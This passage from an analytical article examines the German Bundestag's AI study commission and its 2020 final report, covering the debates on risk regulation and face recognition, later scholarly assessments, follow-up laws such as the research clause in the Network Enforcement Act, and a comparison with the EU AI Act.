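The debate shows why members could go no further. Korkmaz-Emre presented a dissenting opinion in which the SPD asked for several levels of regulation. She said an Instagram filter did not need the same treatment as an autonomous weapon. Under the proposal, lawmakers would assess the risk an application posed to individuals and society before setting requirements. Anyone using an algorithmic system would have to disclose it, so that the authorities could gather evidence and adjust the rules step by step. Korkmaz-Emre thanked the expert member Jan Kuhlen and his association D64 for their part in the dissenting opinion.

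Sitte also wanted stricter rules for higher risks. Schön rejected finely graded risk classes and wanted to regulate by the context in which a system is used, while Brandenburg opposed regulation in advance. Schön and Korkmaz-Emre both wanted to judge the application rather than the technology, but they disagreed about whether the law should sort applications into levels beforehand. An inspection body such as a TÜV could do little without agreement on which systems to test and against what requirements.

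Greis reports a similar case on video surveillance and face recognition. The commission's agreed text asked for a careful weighing of the benefits against possible restrictions of fundamental rights, which almost any government could claim to have done. The SPD wanted to allow such systems in public spaces only in exceptional cases, and the Left rejected them completely because they were not yet reliable enough.

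### Where the commission was specific

The media group developed concrete measures, so Hoffmann goes too far in claiming that no group did. It recommended consistent labelling of texts written by AI. It also wanted open interfaces to give journalists, researchers and market supervisors access to the data of large platforms, but did not specify who should see which data. Although members could not agree on a body to examine algorithms, the group proposed an independent institution to help journalists, police, companies and political bodies check whether pictures and recordings are genuine.

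The proposal for patients to release their health data in stages is more specific than either of Hoffmann's examples. It leaves many details to a ministry, but it clearly gives patients the decision and a right to withdraw. Kolbe told the chamber that members had reached a strong consensus on the opportunities of AI in health, which may explain why they made more progress there than on inspecting algorithms. Consensus was not always needed for a clear position, however, since the majority kept to one on data protection despite the dissent that Dehmel signed.

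The commission had asked for researchers to get access to data from social networks, and Durz said that the governing parties were now trying to write a research clause into the reform of the Network Enforcement Act, Germany's law on illegal content on large platforms. This suggests that the recommendation was concrete enough for lawmakers to use. Durz also cited a reform of competition law to limit the power of large technology companies, but this is weaker evidence of the report's practical use. The reform was one of the coalition's central economic projects and he hoped to see it passed by Christmas, so it can hardly have begun with a report that was eight days old.

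## Scholarly assessments and the years after the report

A year after politicians and journalists responded to the final report in November 2020, Vater and Geitz (2021) published *Künstliche Intelligenz parlamentarisch (mit)gestalten*, a study of 40 years of reports on information technology by the Bundestag's study commissions. They found that recent reports give members of parliament less concrete recommendations than earlier ones did. The article appeared in TATuP, a peer-reviewed journal on technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects to inform decisions about it.

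### Forty years of commissions on computers

Study commissions have dealt with "new information and communication technologies" since the early 1980s, when the Bundestag was also beginning to assess technology systematically. AI came up in their reports early on. Vater and Geitz examined what the reports focus on and how they present it. They link the decline in concrete recommendations to a loss of political ambition, because the newer reports put less emphasis on parliament's role in shaping technology.

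This finding seems to support Hoffmann's charge in Jungle World that the AI commission had produced nothing concrete, but does not prove it. Vater and Geitz describe "current reports" as a group, and the 2020 report could be an exception to the four-decade trend.

In the German abstract, *weniger konkrete Handlungsempfehlungen* can mean either fewer concrete recommendations or less concrete ones. The English abstract uses "less concrete", which fits the AI commission better, since its report had over 230 proposals but many lacked a budget, a deadline or a responsible body.

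Vater and Geitz also focus on advice to members of parliament, whereas the AI commission wrote for the federal government, the states and the European Union as well. A proposal to a ministry may be specific and still give a legislator nothing to do, so some of the decline could reflect a change in whom the commissions were addressing. By 2020 the EU was making much of the law on data and digital markets, which left the Bundestag with less to decide alone than in the 1980s.

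Lack of time is another possible cause. According to the Bundestag's *Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020), the project group on work had only been able to begin discussing the future of social security, and suggested that another body take up the subject after the commission finished. This was an honest way to deal with an unfinished topic, but it meant that the commission's main advice on one of the costliest questions about AI and work was to have others study it further.

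*KI-Systeme* (Humm, Lingner and colleagues, 2021), the introduction to the TATuP issue in which Vater and Geitz published, describes companies struggling to be specific, as the AI commission had. In the same issue, Bernd Beckert found that there were plenty of practical guides to trustworthy AI but that projects had put little of their content into practice. He attributed this partly to pressure to bring products to market quickly and to uncertainty about which principles mattered for which application. The commission faced a similar uncertainty whenever it wrote a rule for "AI" in general, since a credit check and a translation program need different safeguards.

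### Influence through ideas

Scholars disagree about how much political effect study commissions have. Some believe they work slowly and indirectly, by raising awareness of a subject and putting it on the political agenda. If so, a report with vague recommendations could still matter. Humm, Lingner and their co-authors draw a similar lesson from Vater and Geitz's article. They write that current thinking about AI often goes back to how commissions described the subject many years ago, and that today's descriptions will shape later decisions.

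The AI commission's most important description of this kind was its clarification of AI, which it offered in place of a definition. The European Union needed a definition for its AI Act, the regulation it adopted in 2024, and stayed close to the one used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The commission's way of describing AI had no obvious influence on this part of the law.

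The commission's low expectations of human-like AI also soon became outdated. Humm, Lingner and their co-authors similarly wrote in 2021 that such "strong" AI was not within reach and that every application so far had been built for special tasks. General-purpose language models came into wide public use at the end of 2022, and the AI Act has a separate chapter of duties for the companies that provide them. The scope the commission had chosen gave it little reason to prepare parliament for these developments.

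Academic interest in the commission continued. Goldmann (2023) presented the commission's work in *Artificial Intelligence in the German Parliament* at a public policy conference in Toronto, on a panel about how emerging technologies change policy and regulatory agendas. Researchers have also used the report as a source of requirements for designing AI in Germany, alongside the work of the government's Data Ethics Commission and the European Commission's expert group on AI. Bitkom had predicted a similar use when it called the report a reference work.

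### A Trojan horse and a notice from Munich

Oliver Bülchmann (2021) wrote a more pointed response, *Ist die künstliche Intelligenz (KI) ein trojanisches Pferd für Demokratie*, for Wirtschaftsinformatik & Management, a journal on business computing. He asked whether AI is a Trojan horse for democracy and personal freedom. He subtitled the commentary a *Zwischenruf* (an interjection shouted during a parliamentary debate) on the commission's report.

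The image of a Trojan horse suggests a danger hidden in something people have willingly accepted. This concern differs from Hoffmann's complaint about vague measures, because on this view, precise proposals for spreading AI through schools, hospitals and ministries could make a report more worrying.

The media group's proposed limits on targeting voters directly addressed one such danger. The question in Bülchmann's title applies more strongly to face recognition, where the agreed text was vague. But his commentary is two pages long, too short to test an 800-page report chapter by chapter, so it deserves less weight as an assessment of the report than Vater and Geitz's comparison.

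Sami Haddadin, then acting director of the Technical University of Munich's school of robotics and machine intelligence, was one of the commission's 19 expert members. MIRMI, the university's robotics institute, named him in a short notice, *The AI-Study Commission published its final report*, and relayed the commission's message that AI should support people in solving problems and reduce dangerous, physically demanding and repetitive work. It added that values should guide the technology's development and that its risks should be weighed and, if necessary, limited.

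The notice is friendly, but it only restates the report. MIRMI chose principles that almost every party could accept and did not mention the dissenting opinions. It also called the 19 members of parliament "government representatives", although many belonged to the opposition, and dated the report to 26 October, two days before the handover. That may be the day the commission adopted the text, since the notice links to a news item about the adoption.

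### Laws passed in 2021

Laws and spending decisions that resemble the commission's recommendations may have other origins. The commission wanted far more money for research, and in December 2020 the government updated its AI strategy and raised planned spending up to 2025 from three to five billion euros. The report did not cause this increase, because the governing parties had agreed on it in June, before the report was published, as part of their economic response to the pandemic.

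The Bundestag's works-council law, the *Betriebsrätemodernisierungsgesetz*, came into force in June 2021. Under the law, an outside expert counts as necessary whenever a works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The council therefore no longer has to argue with the employer about whether it needs one, though the two sides must still agree on details such as the expert and the fee. Employers must also inform the works council in good time about planned changes to working procedures that involve AI.

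This fits the commission's recommendation to update co-determination and is much more specific than the executive summary. The SPD is the most obvious link between the recommendation and the law. René Röspel had listed expanded co-determination among the points his party won in the commission, and another Social Democrat, Hubertus Heil, ran the ministry that drafted the law. The party wanted stronger works councils both in the commission and in government, so it may well have passed the same law without the report.

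The evidence of uptake is better for research on social networks. In 2021 the governing parties added a research clause to the Network Enforcement Act. Hansjörg Durz of the CDU/CSU had spoken of this clause in the November debate. It gave researchers a right to information about how networks automatically detect content for removal, and about the spread of content that users had complained about.

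Durz connected the recommendation with the law before the law existed, which makes this a stronger case than a similarity noticed afterwards. His speech still shows only that a member of the governing coalition saw the clause as a response to the commission. The right was also narrower than the media group's proposal, which had included journalists and market supervisors, and it did not last long. In 2024 Germany repealed most of the Network Enforcement Act because the EU's Digital Services Act, which has its own rules on data access for researchers, had replaced it.

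### The AI Act and the commission's disagreements

The AI Act is the kind of separate AI law that Bitkom had rejected on the day of the handover. It covers all sectors, prohibits a few practices and sets the strictest requirements for a list of high-risk uses. The comparison below is between the commission's agreed text and the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024.

| Question | Commission's agreed text, 2020 | AI Act, 2024 |
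|---|---|---|
| Sorting systems by risk in advance | Members divided | Prohibited practices and a list of high-risk uses |
| Starting point for regulation | Existing rules in each sector | One regulation for all sectors, linked to existing product law |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | New rules, depending on the context | A general duty, unless it is obvious |
| Questioning a decision | Enough information for those affected | A right to an explanation for many high-risk uses |
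| Face recognition in public places | Careful weighing of benefits and rights | A ban on real-time use by police, with exceptions |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Work towards a worldwide ban | No rules, since the Act leaves out military systems |

The Act goes further than the agreed text on the questions that had divided the commission. It is closer to the SPD's dissenting opinion on levels of regulation and to the party's position on face recognition. Its high-risk list includes software that rates job applicants or the creditworthiness of individuals, the examples Hoffmann had given of what an "Algorithmen-TÜV" should inspect.

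The SPD's dissent is an unlikely source for the Act. The European Commission had already proposed concentrating on high-risk applications in its White Paper of February 2020, eight months before the Bundestag received the report. The White Paper mentions the five risk levels of the German government's Data Ethics Commission, so the idea had a documented route from Germany to Brussels outside the Bundestag's commission. The Bundestag's commission had itself recommended building on the White Paper.

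The European Parliament (2020) published a written question asking the European Commission for its assessment of the final report and for practical steps to help the EU catch up with other nations. The questioner thought that Germany lagged behind the United States and China but was clearly ahead of the EU in its practical approach to AI. The question shows that the report was known in the European Parliament, but not that it affected the law.

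Berg's objection to a law that singles out AI did not prevail, although the Act addresses part of his concern. The Act is not technology-neutral, because it applies only to systems that fit its definition of AI. For these systems, most duties depend on what the system is used for, and many ordinary applications carry few or none. The Act also leaves much of the supervision of regulated products and banks to the authorities already responsible for them, as both Berg and the commission had wanted. Member states had to assign the remaining responsibilities, and Germany's implementing law dates from June 2026.

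### Twenty recommendations instead of 230

According to heise online's *Commission Competition and AI*, a new advisory body, the Commission on Competition and AI, presented 20 recommendations to the federal government in 2026, after five meetings and half a year of work. The study commission and its project groups had needed two years and 94 meetings to produce more than 230. A minister can read 20 recommendations in one sitting and ask the ministry to respond to each, which is hardly possible with the longer list.

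The shorter list was easier to use, but it left open which recommendations should come first and who would pay for them. heise online found that the proposals varied greatly in scope, as did those in the study commission's executive summary. Politicians were likely to agree on the wish for targeted support of German and European products and for reliable conditions, but the details quickly became contentious. The study commission had run into the same difficulty with its digital tax and its risk classes.
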